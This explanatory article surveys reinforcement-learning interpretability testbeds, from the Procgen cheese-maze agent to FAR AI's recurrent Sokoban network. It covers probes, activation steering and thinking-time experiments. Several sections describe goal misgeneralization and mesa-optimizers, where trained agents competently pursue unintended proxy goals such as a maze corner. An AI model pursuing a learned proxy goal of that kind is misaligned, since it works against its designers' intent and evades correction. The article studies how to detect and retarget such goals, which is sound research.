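# Reinforcement-learning testbeds after Procgen for interpreting agents' plans and goals

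## What it means to look for plans and goals inside a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. The game or simulator in which it acts is called the environment. Training, rather than a programmer, determines how the agent acts by gradually adjusting the numerical weights of a neural network, so an agent can play very well while its makers have little idea how. Interpretability researchers examine the network to work out what it computes. Two of their questions about game-playing agents are whether an agent plans ahead and which goal it pursues. They study both in testbeds, which consist of an environment and the agents trained in it and are small enough to analyze in detail.

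A maze is about the simplest case in which it makes sense to ask about both an agent's plans and its goals. The maze is seen from above, and the agent steers a mouse from the bottom left corner through corridors that contain a piece of cheese.

### Training an agent to solve a maze

At each step the agent receives an observation (here, a picture of the maze) and chooses whether to move up, down, left or right. It earns a reward only when the mouse reaches the cheese. The policy is the part of the agent that turns observations into actions. Many agents also contain a value function, or critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state. Distant rewards usually count for less, so a good critic assigns a higher value when the mouse is three squares from the cheese than when it is thirty squares away.

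Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard algorithm for training a policy. The agent plays for a while, and the algorithm compares what followed each action with what the critic had predicted. The difference is the action's advantage, A. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage less probable. The clipped objective in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) guards against a few lucky runs changing the policy too much in one update. If r is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, PPO maximises the smaller of r × A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A, where "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For example, suppose ε is 0.2 and the mouse made a successful turn with probability 0.5 under the old policy. Raising that probability above 0.6 in the same update doesn't increase the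 objective any further.

An agent trained like this is model-free, meaning that nobody gives it, or explicitly teaches it, a model of the maze that it could use to compute where a move will lead.

A feedforward network computes its output in one pass and carries nothing over from earlier steps, so the same picture always produces the same computation. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state from one step to the next, so it could go on improving a route while the mouse is walking.

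Much of the early work used Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games for testing how well agents generalise. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the suite. A program generates the levels at random, so memorising a few of them does not help. The agent is usually a small convolutional network (one that applies the same filters at every position of an image) that receives a 64 by 64 pixel image and has no memory. Cobbe and colleagues designed the games to need very little memory, and wrote that success depends mainly on recognising the important objects and making the right low-level movements. This suits a test of generalisation but makes Procgen a less obvious place to look for planning.

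### Does the agent plan?

A mouse that runs straight to the cheese may or may not have worked out the route beforehand. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, treat plans as sequences of possible future actions and set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence how it acts. Suppose the mouse is a trained agent at a fork where the left-hand route ends at a wall. To meet these conditions, its network would have to represent each route separately and predict that the left one ends at a wall, and the agent's turn to the right would have to depend on that prediction.

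Reinforcement-learning researchers had usually reserved the word "planning" for agents with an explicit world model, such as MuZero, which runs a tree search through a learned model of its game before each move. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement because it would rule out model-free agents by definition. They require only that the agent predict consequences in some way, and note that classical AI and neuroscience define planning in much the same way. Their definition covers planning when the agent chooses an action, but not the use of a model during training to improve a policy.

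The condition about evaluation is the most important because a network can find a route without meeting it. One well-known method for solving mazes is to block off dead ends until none remain, then follow the corridor that is left. This method is reliable when only one route leads to the cheese, as in Procgen's mazes, and it never compares candidate routes. An observer can't distinguish it from a search just by watching the mouse.

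Failing to find a plan is just as hard to interpret. The agent may not have needed a plan to solve the maze. The network may have had too few layers to compute one, since a feedforward network has to complete any search within a fixed number of layers. Or the researchers may have looked for a plan in the wrong form. If they searched for a list of moves, for example, they could miss a plan stored as directions assigned to squares of the maze.

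In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below", as "meta" is for "above"), and the objective inside it is its mesa-objective. The objective of the training process is the base objective. A bottle cap, their example of something that is not an optimizer, keeps water in the bottle very well but runs no search; its designer did the searching. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, and good behaviour alone cannot establish it. The three conditions of Bush and colleagues are slightly weaker, since an agent could meet them even if no part of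 its network could be identified as the objective.

### Which goal did it learn?

If the cheese is in the top right corner of every training maze, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right corner" earn exactly the same reward, and training gives no reason to prefer the first. The corner is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earns nearly the same reward as the true one during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a Procgen agent this way. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still ran to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training. A mouse that got stuck against a wall would instead have lost its abilities, a more ordinary and probably less dangerous failure.

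To make "competent pursuit" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable a path is if it comes from an agent maximising some reward, not necessarily the intended one, with how probable it is if it comes from a "device", a policy with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the path earns little of the intended reward but is more probable under the agent explanation. In a grid world small enough for the calculation, a path to the goal's old location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means more probable). For a policy that had memorised its moves and then got stuck, the values were 72 and 69. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes intractable in larger environments. It also classifies only behaviour, so it would not distinguish a mouse whose network compares routes and picks the one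 that ends in the corner from a mouse whose reflexes happen to lead there.

Goal misgeneralization does not require a mesa-optimizer, and Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate one. A mesa-optimizer could also have the intended goal. Whether an agent is a mesa-optimizer still matters for predicting its behavior. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to pursue its objective more consistently in new situations, because it computes its actions from that objective.

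A maze with the cheese away from the corner is a distinguishing level, a term from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) for a level in which the proxy goal and the true goal lead to different behaviour. Such levels are the basic tool for telling goals apart, but they separate only the goals that somebody has thought of. In CoinRun, a Procgen platform game in which the training levels always had the coin at the right-hand end, the agent might have learned to move right or to move towards the end wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, although the critic had assigned the highest value to standing just in front. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies, so an agent's value function may not reveal the goal its policy pursues.

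### Reading the network with linear probes

Behaviour alone does not settle what an agent's plans and goals are, so researchers also examine the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an observation. The most common tool is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train after the agent has been trained, to predict a chosen concept from the activations. For each possible answer k, it learns a list of weights wₖ, multiplies them with the activations g, and adds up the products. It then predicts the answer with the highest total. Researchers keep the probe this simple so that it has little capacity to compute the answer itself.

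The concept can be something that hasn't happened yet. Bush and colleagues let their agent finish an episode, then label each square by what the agent went on to do there. In the maze, each square's label would be the direction from which the mouse next enters it, or "never" if it doesn't. If a probe can predict these labels while the mouse is still at the start, the network holds information about the mouse's future route.

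Nobody can tell whether a probe's score is high or low without a comparison, a point *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) illustrates with a hypothetical score of 87.8. Bush and colleagues compare against a baseline probe, which is the same classifier trained on the raw observation. The location of the cheese is plain in the observation, so a baseline probe may find it too, in which case the agent's activations add nothing. The agent's future route is a better target for probing, because a linear classifier cannot easily get it from the observation. Other controls probe a network with random weights, or shuffle the labels to measure how much the probe can memorise.

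Even a probe that beats every baseline does not prove that the network uses the information the probe decodes. The mouse that always runs to the corner, for example, has the cheese in its picture, and the early layers of a convolutional network tend to preserve where things are. A probe could quite possibly locate the cheese in every test maze while the mouse ignores it. Someone who saw only the probe's score would wrongly conclude that the agent was seeking the cheese. Probing only in the training mazes would be even worse, because the cheese is in the corner there and a probe for one would also locate the other.

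Probes can recover information from a network even when its task does not require that information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When networks started from random vectors instead, probes for tense scored only 60 to 63%.

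### Changing the network to test the reading

The remedy is a causal intervention, which means changing the activations or the weights and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Suppose that the probe reads "right" at the fork. Bush and colleagues' method would add the probe's weights for "left" to the activations at that square (g′ = g + wₖ, where k is now "left"). If the mouse turns left, the direction that the probe found has an effect on behaviour. Any large enough change might disrupt the network, so they repeat the edit with vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to about the same size. The edit must also be strong enough to have an effect, but not so strong that it pushes the activations outside the range that occurred in training.

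Researchers can also erase information from a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how to subtract from the activations whatever lies along the probe's direction and see what the network can no longer do. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. A successful edit doesn't explain the mechanism either, because it may work through unintended pathways. Barez and colleagues would use probes mainly to generate hypotheses, then test them with interventions. When applied to planning, an intervention most directly tests whether plans influence action. If a mouse follows an edited route, that doesn't show that its network evaluates routes.

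The corresponding test for goals is retargeting, which means editing a network so that it pursues a different goal with the same abilities. If researchers have found where a maze-solving network encodes its destination, they should be able to replace that destination with another square and have the agent navigate there. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports partial success with a Procgen agent, a mouse trained to reach cheese, though moving the cheese itself worked better.

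### Why the speed of the simulator matters

Looking for plans and goals requires training many agents. A proxy goal found in one network may be an accident of its random starting weights, or seed, and the only way to find out is to train again with other seeds. Finding out when a plan or goal first appears requires checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, and new probes for each of them. Cobbe and colleagues report that a standard Procgen run, 200 million steps on one game, takes about 24 GPU hours and 60 CPU hours. At that rate, training on ten variants of the maze with five seeds each would take about 1,200 GPU hours and 3,000 CPU hours.

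Much of this time goes to moving data between processors. Traditionally, the game runs on the ordinary processor and the network runs on an accelerator, a chip such as a GPU that performs many calculations at once, so observations and actions must pass between them at every step. Environments written in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for accelerators, can avoid this transfer. *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how to run the game, the choice of actions and the learning on the same chips. *Jumanji* (2023), a collection of JAX environments, tests the effect directly by moving first the learning, then the choice of actions and finally the game onto a GPU. Most of the gain in speed came from moving the game.

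*Jaxnasium* (Ponse, Plaat and Moerland, 2026), a library for training agents across such environments, describes how one JAX operation compiles the whole training loop and another turns the code for a single maze into code that advances thousands of mazes together. For this to work, the programmer must give every array a size that is known in advance and write a step function that keeps no hidden state. The function receives the complete state of the maze and returns the next one. Most existing games don't meet these requirements, so somebody has to rewrite them.

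In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained an agent for a billion steps in under an hour on a single GPU, although with a different game and newer hardware than the Procgen figure. *NAVIX* (2024), a JAX version of a popular set of grid worlds, lets researchers train thousands of agents in parallel on one accelerator. The rule about hidden state also helps with interpretability, because it makes the whole maze one explicit object. A researcher can copy that object in the middle of an episode, move the cheese in one copy, and run both on from the same point with the same random numbers.

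## The Procgen maze network and the questions it left open

Goal misgeneralization is easy to see in the Procgen maze, where the mouse still runs to the corner when the cheese is moved elsewhere. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for the cause inside one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Their paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), is among the most detailed studies of a Procgen agent's goals, but it leaves open whether the mouse plans.

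### The network and its mazes

Procgen normally puts the cheese on a random square of the maze. Langosco and colleagues confined it to a region in the top right corner and trained a separate network for each size of region, starting with a single square. Networks trained with larger regions found the cheese more often when it could be anywhere, but they still used its usual position in training as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

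Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network trained with a region of 5 by 5 squares. Discussion under the team's first online post about the network showed that this choice matters. With a region this large, going to the corner is no longer enough to earn the full reward in training, because the mouse still has to find the cheese when it gets there. Training therefore favoured some response to the cheese itself.

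The network has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. Like most Procgen agents, it has no memory. Langosco and colleagues trained it with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, each up to 25 squares wide. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode.

Mini and colleagues ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the mouse had to choose at a "decision square", where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese, as its designers wanted, in 71.4% of these mazes. The networks trained with the two smallest regions, by contrast, did not pursue cheese away from the corner.

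The team then used logistic regression (a statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features) to predict the choice from the maze's layout. With three distances as features, the prediction was right in 82.4% of mazes. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from that square in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is odd, since only the number of steps determines how soon the reward arrives. The team took this as a sign that visual closeness to the cheese triggers the pursuit.

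I would not lean on that.

 

The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance is weak. Straight-line distance and walking distance are correlated in most mazes, and leaving either out of the model lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the team repeated the analysis on 13 of the networks, the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one. The coefficients for the other two distances had the expected sign in all 13.

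### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, one for each filter. A layer about halfway through the mouse's network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. The team inspected the channels by eye while moving the cheese, and found 11 whose high values moved with it. In channel 55, for example, the activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere.

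Mini and colleagues tested whether these 11 channels affect the mouse's moves by replacing their activations with those the network had computed for a different maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the location of the cheese, the swap should have no effect on the moves when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, swaps with the cheese in the same place changed the most probable move at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place.

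The gap supports the team's reading, but the 11% means that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's location. A second measurement gave weaker support. Averaged over every free square of 30 mazes, the swap changed the move probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when its location was random. For 11 other channels picked at random, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%, respectively. The team had expected a clearer result, and pointed out that this kind of average cannot distinguish many trivial changes from a few decisive ones.

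### Redirecting the mouse

In its best-known experiment, the team set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a square of their choice, and let the rest of the network compute as usual. The mouse often walked towards that square and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated a normalised path probability:

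P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps on the shortest route to the square, and each p is the probability that the mouse makes the right move at one of those steps. Taking the t-th root makes long and short routes comparable. In 13 by 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels with a smaller value of +1.0.

These numbers are not success rates. With a P of 0.647, the mouse has only about a 1.3% chance of making every move correctly on a ten-step route. It will arrive more often than that because it can recover from a wrong move, but P does not measure how much more often.

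The mouse was less likely to go to squares further from the route to the top right corner, although the edit raised the probability at every distance. Nobody had measured how often redirection succeeded in the largest mazes, but in the comments on the online post, a member of the team guessed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, which suggests that other parts of the network track the cheese too.

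Mini and colleagues also steered the mouse without picking out any channels. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference in activations the "cheese vector". In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector at every later step made the mouse much less likely to choose the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar "top-right vector" drew the mouse to that corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

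The cheese vector probably works by keeping the network from detecting the cheese. It often made the agent behave as it would in a maze with no cheese, and it transferred to another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. If the vector had weakened a general tendency to seek cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was.

### A goal, or a belief about where the cheese is?

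Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, and that its representations of these goals are redundant (many channels encode the same location), distributed and retargetable.

A reader of the online post objected that channel 55 might encode only the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. In that case, the edited mouse still wants cheese but has been misled, as if someone had painted a second piece of cheese on the picture. One team member replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a location that normally contains cheese, so changing the location counts as changing the motivation. Another argued that different channels encourage the mouse to pursue cheese under different conditions.

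The objection seems right about what the edit shows. The edit establishes that a location stored in these channels influences where the mouse goes, but it does not identify anything in the network that makes cheese, rather than some other object, worth reaching. The team also acknowledged they did not yet understand how the rest of the network uses the channels.

A follow-up on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), compares mazes that differ by a single wall, placed so that the way to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, the activations of channel 121 have a high sum when the mouse should go up. This signal is reliable when the cheese is in the training region, but elsewhere the channel often indicates the way to the corner instead, and the mouse still goes up.

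If that signal causes the error, removing it should help in mazes where "up" is usually wrong. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, setting channel 121 to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The post's hypothesis is that many separate components each favour a particular move, some in response to the cheese and some in response to the corner, and the final layers add up their outputs. Such a network could appear to choose between two goals without representing either as a goal.

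Dedicated cheese channels may also be specific to games with only one object to find. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines a smaller feedforward network trained on Heist. In this Procgen game, the agent collects blue, green and red keys to open locks on the way to a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths. With the locks removed, the agent still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one late convolutional layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time. The agent could still navigate, but according to the summary, such large shifts may not work through the mechanism the network normally uses to choose a target.

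### Why the maze could not settle whether the mouse plans

None of these experiments tested whether the network represents candidate routes or compares them. The maze also has only one route to the cheese, so an agent has little to compare.

A February 2023 experiment at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, suggests that a network can learn to solve such mazes by eliminating dead ends. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a recurrent network that learned from pictures with the correct path painted in, so it was not a reinforcement-learning agent. After training it on 9 by 9 mazes, the researcher gave it a 33 by 33 maze and plotted its output after each of 40 rounds of computation.

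The network appeared to mark the two ends of the path as positive and all dead ends as negative, then spread these marks along the corridors. A junction stayed unmarked until marks had reached it along all but one of its branches. It then became negative if all those marks were negative, and positive otherwise. This procedure always finishes because the maze has no loops.

The plots come from a single test maze and a different kind of network, so they are not evidence that the mouse fills dead ends. Channel 121 is evidence against an even simpler account, that the mouse just heads up and right until cheese is nearby. Its activations changed when a single wall altered the route to the cheese, so the network takes some account of the layout, though it is still unclear how.

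Mistakes in the maze also reduce the reward very little. The mouse can always turn round, and Langosco and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so walking ten squares into a dead end and ten squares back reduces the value of the cheese by about 2%. Training therefore put little pressure on the network to look ahead before moving. In Sokoban, by contrast, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

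The architecture also ruled out testing whether the mouse makes better choices when given more time to compute, as an agent that plans might, because a feedforward network cannot use extra time. Feedforward networks may still contain plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report a plan representation that causally affects behaviour in a feedforward network as well as in their recurrent one.

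### Why some researchers chose other testbeds

When FAR AI's researchers released a recurrent Sokoban agent in July 2024, they wrote that there was already plenty of conceptual work on mesa-optimizers and many good ideas for experiments, but that very little of the experimental work had been done. They attributed this partly to the lack of a clear-cut example of a mesa-optimizer to study, and offered the Sokoban agent as one.

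That search began with the maze experiment. In *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, the researcher considered the network technically a learned optimizer because it could connect any two points, but judged its range of goals too limited to be very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) give a further reason for using Sokoban, whose simple rules and strategic complexity had already made it a benchmark for planning algorithms. They hoped eventually to detect mesa-optimizers automatically and modify their goals or planning. A researcher who later searched for goals in the survival game Craftax wanted instead an environment with no single end goal and many interdependent tasks.

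The minor consequences of mistakes and the lack of thinking time may also belong on this list, but that is an inference. Taufeeque and colleagues describe Sokoban as requiring "sequential, irreversible decisions" without contrasting it with Procgen, and the maze network that FAR AI moved on from was not a Procgen agent. The speed of JAX environments probably also drew researchers away from the original Procgen code, though it would not explain the choice of Sokoban.

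Researchers interested in goals had less reason to switch from the maze to other testbeds, and many kept using it. The Heist agent is a feedforward network that plays a Procgen game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rebuilds the cheese maze in JAX with a fixed size and randomly placed blocks, so a maze can have more than one shortest route to the cheese.

It is debatable whether Sokoban supplied the clear-cut example. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their network does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. In later conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the same group nevertheless called the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

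## A recurrent network that plays Sokoban better when given time to think

The first evidence that the Sokoban network plans came from its behaviour. It solves more levels if it computes for a few extra steps before its first move. This result is interesting but inconclusive, for reasons that depend on the game and on how the network is built.

### A level that one greedy push can lose

Sokoban (Japanese for "warehouse keeper") is a puzzle game from the early 1980s. The player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Any box may go on any target. A push moves one box one square, and works only if the square on the far side of the box is free. Since the player cannot pull, a box in a corner is stuck there, and a box against a long wall can only slide along it.

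Here is a small level, a room of four by four squares with walls on all sides:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | | | target |
| **2** | | | | player |
| **3** | | | | box 1 |
| **4** | | box 2 | | target |

The greedy move is to step down, which immediately pushes box 1 onto the target at d4 but makes the level unwinnable. Box 1 is then stuck in that corner, and box 2, which lies against the bottom wall, can't reach any other target. To win, the player has to walk round to d4, push box 1 up to d1, walk to a4 and push box 2 two squares to the right. This takes 13 moves.

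In the version of the game that FAR AI used, the agent earns 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking a box off, earns 10 for finishing and loses 0.1 for every step. The 13-move solution therefore earns 10.7. The greedy move earns 0.9 immediately, but an agent that then wanders until the 120-step limit ends with −11. In the Procgen maze, by contrast, a wrong turn reduced the agent's return very little.

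Larger levels can be extremely hard. Joseph Culberson proved that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. His construction turns a simple theoretical computer with a finite tape into a level that has a solution only if the computer accepts its input. Solutions can also be very long. *An exponential construction for Sokoban* (Potma, 2018) chains together N copies of a room so that the player must return to the start at least 2^N times.

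These results concern levels of unlimited size, but the levels used to study this agent are small. They come from Boxoban, a public collection from DeepMind in which every level has four boxes, four targets and at most 8 by 8 squares inside the outer wall. Four boxes and a player fit into that space in at most about 38 million ways, few enough for a computer to search. FAR AI's researchers found optimal solutions with A*, a standard search algorithm, in a few seconds to 15 minutes per level. PSPACE-completeness therefore does not prove that an agent has to search to play Boxoban well.

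### The network, one move at a time

Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They named it Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC(D,N), where D is the number of layers and N is the number of times the layers run per move. DRC(3,3) did best in almost all of the games they tested.

In FAR AI's copy, the input is a 10 by 10 image with one pixel per square, coloured according to what is on the square. Two convolutional layers, the encoder, turn the image into a grid of features. The grid then goes to three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent unit with gates that control what it stores, and a ConvLSTM layer has such a memory at every square of the board, here with 32 channels. Each time a layer runs, it updates the memory c and computes an output h:

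c′ = f × c + i × u

h′ = o × tanh(c′)

The gate f sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps, i sets how much of the new content u it adds, and o sets how much of the result it passes on. The layer computes f, i, o and u for each square from the encoded image, its own previous output and the output of the layer below, using the values at that square and its eight neighbours.

One run through layers 1, 2 and 3 is a tick. Layer 1 has no layer below it, so it receives the output of layer 3 from the previous tick. With three ticks per move, information can pass through nine layers in sequence, although the network has only three sets of layer weights. If s is the whole hidden state, x the encoded image and F one tick, a move computes

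s′ = F(F(F(s, x), x), x)

After the last tick, the network flattens the output of layer 3 into a list and feeds it to 256 hidden units. The policy head uses these units to compute a probability for each of the four directions, and the value head uses them to estimate future reward. The hidden state carries over to the next move.

The convolutions move information one square per layer, so at most nine squares per move. A shortcut called pool-and-inject also gives each layer the average and maximum of its channels over the whole board, but not where on the board those values came from. The network may therefore need several moves to work out a long, winding route. This inference from the architecture is one reason to expect extra time to help.

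The DRC has no built-in search. To find out whether planning could arise anyway, Guez and colleagues compared it with networks whose structure copies a planning algorithm. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of ordinary Boxoban test levels. An agent that simulates future moves with a learned model solved 84%, and a network built to imitate value iteration (a classic method for computing the best route from every position) solved 56%. But a large feedforward network, a ResNet, solved 96%, so a high score on these levels doesn't require recurrence either.

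### What extra time does

Guez and colleagues took what they called a "behaviourist approach" to planning. They expected an agent that plans to generalise to new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of additional time, and their agent did well on all three. When they trained it on only 10,000 levels, its solve rate was 6.5% lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5% lower for the smaller DRC(1,1). When they raised the number of boxes from four to seven, its solve rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for DRC(1,1).

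To test whether extra time helped, the researchers made the agent take actions with no effect for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing. With this extra time, DRC networks solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. An LSTM without the grid-shaped memory did not improve, so having a memory was not enough to benefit from the extra time.

DeepMind did not release the agent, but FAR AI published a replication in July 2024. In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) trained a DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters for 2.003 billion steps on 900,000 levels. They used IMPALA, which, like PPO, trains a policy and a critic together. Taufeeque and colleagues mention that agents trained with PPO solved substantially fewer levels in preliminary runs.

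The levels come in three grades: unfiltered, medium and hard. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) list the size of each set in *boxoban levels*. All of the agent's training levels were unfiltered, meaning they came straight from the level generator. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues kept levels that a DRC(1,1), with its memory wiped at every step, failed to solve in ten attempts. For the 3,332 hard levels, they kept those that a DRC(3,3) with extra training on medium levels failed to solve. "Hard" therefore means hard for networks of this kind, not necessarily for a person or a search algorithm.

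Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared their DRC with a ResNet that has 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many:

| Levels | DRC(3,3) | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Medium | 76.6% | 59.4% |
| Medium, with six thinking steps | 81.3% | not applicable |
| Hard | 42.8% | 26.2% |

The network did best with six thinking steps, and more did not help. With six, it solved 4.7 percentage points more of the medium levels, equal to about a fifth of those it otherwise failed. Bush and colleagues confirmed the effect on medium and hard levels in the DRC agent they studied.

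The average improvement includes some levels on which the network did worse. With six thinking steps, 6.87% of the medium levels went from unsolved to solved, but 2.23% went from solved to unsolved. The network also found a better solution to 19% of the levels and a worse one to 5%.

On the newly solved levels, the extra time seems to help the network avoid the mistake from the small level above, an early push that looks harmless or even earns a reward but makes the rest impossible. With thinking steps, the network placed the first three boxes later than it had without them, and the fourth box earlier. In one example, the network without thinking steps nudged one box to the right and then went to put a second on its target. By then, a third box could no longer reach its own target. With thinking steps, the network started with the second box and solved the level.

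### The benefit appears early in training

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested copies of the network saved during training, with and without eight thinking steps. The benefit of thinking was already strong after 70 million training steps, less than 4% of the way through. Taufeeque and colleagues report in a later version of the same paper that the benefit grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

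They favour the explanation that the network developed better heuristics, so that fewer medium levels needed extra time, and also became better at taking that time by itself when it was needed. The benefit may also have shrunk because there were fewer failures left to fix. Between 100 million and 2 billion steps of training, the share of medium levels that the network solved without added thinking steps rose from 47.9% to 76.6%, which left fewer than half as many failures. Thinking steps could therefore have worked as well as ever on the remaining levels and still helped less overall.

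### Pacing

On some levels, the network also walks back and forth without touching a box, losing 0.1 reward per step, before solving the puzzle. In one of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' examples, it crossed the level several times before its first push. When given six thinking steps, it went straight to the first box and played the same solution.

They called this pacing and suggested that the network does it to get more time to compute. To measure it, they counted cycles, stretches of play that begin and end in the same state of the game. They found 13,702 cycles on the medium levels, and most of these began within the first five steps. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles.

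They also intervened later in the game, making the network take N thinking steps whenever it was about to enter a cycle of N steps. In 82% of cases, no new cycle began during the next N steps. In at least 60% of levels, the network then went through the same states as it had after the original cycle for at least 30 steps, the median solution length on the training levels. The walking itself therefore seems to matter little in most cycles.

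I

 

These results fit the idea that the network moves in cycles to gain time for computation. They also fit the simpler idea that it moves aimlessly until it has selected a first push. Thinking steps would remove the cycles in either case.

Taufeeque and colleagues later trained new networks for 800 million steps with an additional action, standing still. They varied its penalty from 0.05 to 0.1, while the penalty for a move was always 0.1. The networks stood still more when the penalty for doing so was smaller, but the total number of steps they spent in cycles or standing still remained about the same. Training evidently preserved the delay and reduced its penalty where possible. This is hard to explain if the cycles are accidents, though Taufeeque and colleagues think a small fraction of them are.

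A rough calculation suggests that pacing on every level would lower the network's average reward. Solving a level rather than failing it is worth around 20 points, counting the final reward and the penalty for wandering until time runs out. On unfiltered levels, the network fails only 0.7% of the time, so even if six steps of pacing rescued every failure, the network would gain about 0.14 points per level and lose 0.6. Pacing therefore raises the average reward only if the network does it selectively. The same arithmetic supports a remark by Taufeeque and colleagues that greedy play may be reasonable given the penalty for each step, since solving slightly fewer levels more quickly can earn more overall.

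### Planning or complicated heuristics?

Guez and colleagues judged the agent by its behaviour because a network might imitate a model-based planner almost perfectly without containing a model. The DRC plans by that standard, but it is an open question whether it meets the three conditions of Bush and colleagues, which concern what happens inside the network. None of the results so far shows that the network represents candidate plans or predicts their consequences.

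When FAR AI's researchers posted their results online, a reader asked how they could tell planning apart from ordinary feature extraction. Extra steps might just make the network behave like a deeper feedforward network, which recognises more complicated patterns on the board. This is a good objection, because FAR AI's earlier maze network, which seemed to fill in dead ends, also needed many rounds of computation for a large maze but didn't need to compare one route with another. Improving with extra time shows that a network builds up its answer gradually, as many procedures other than search also do.

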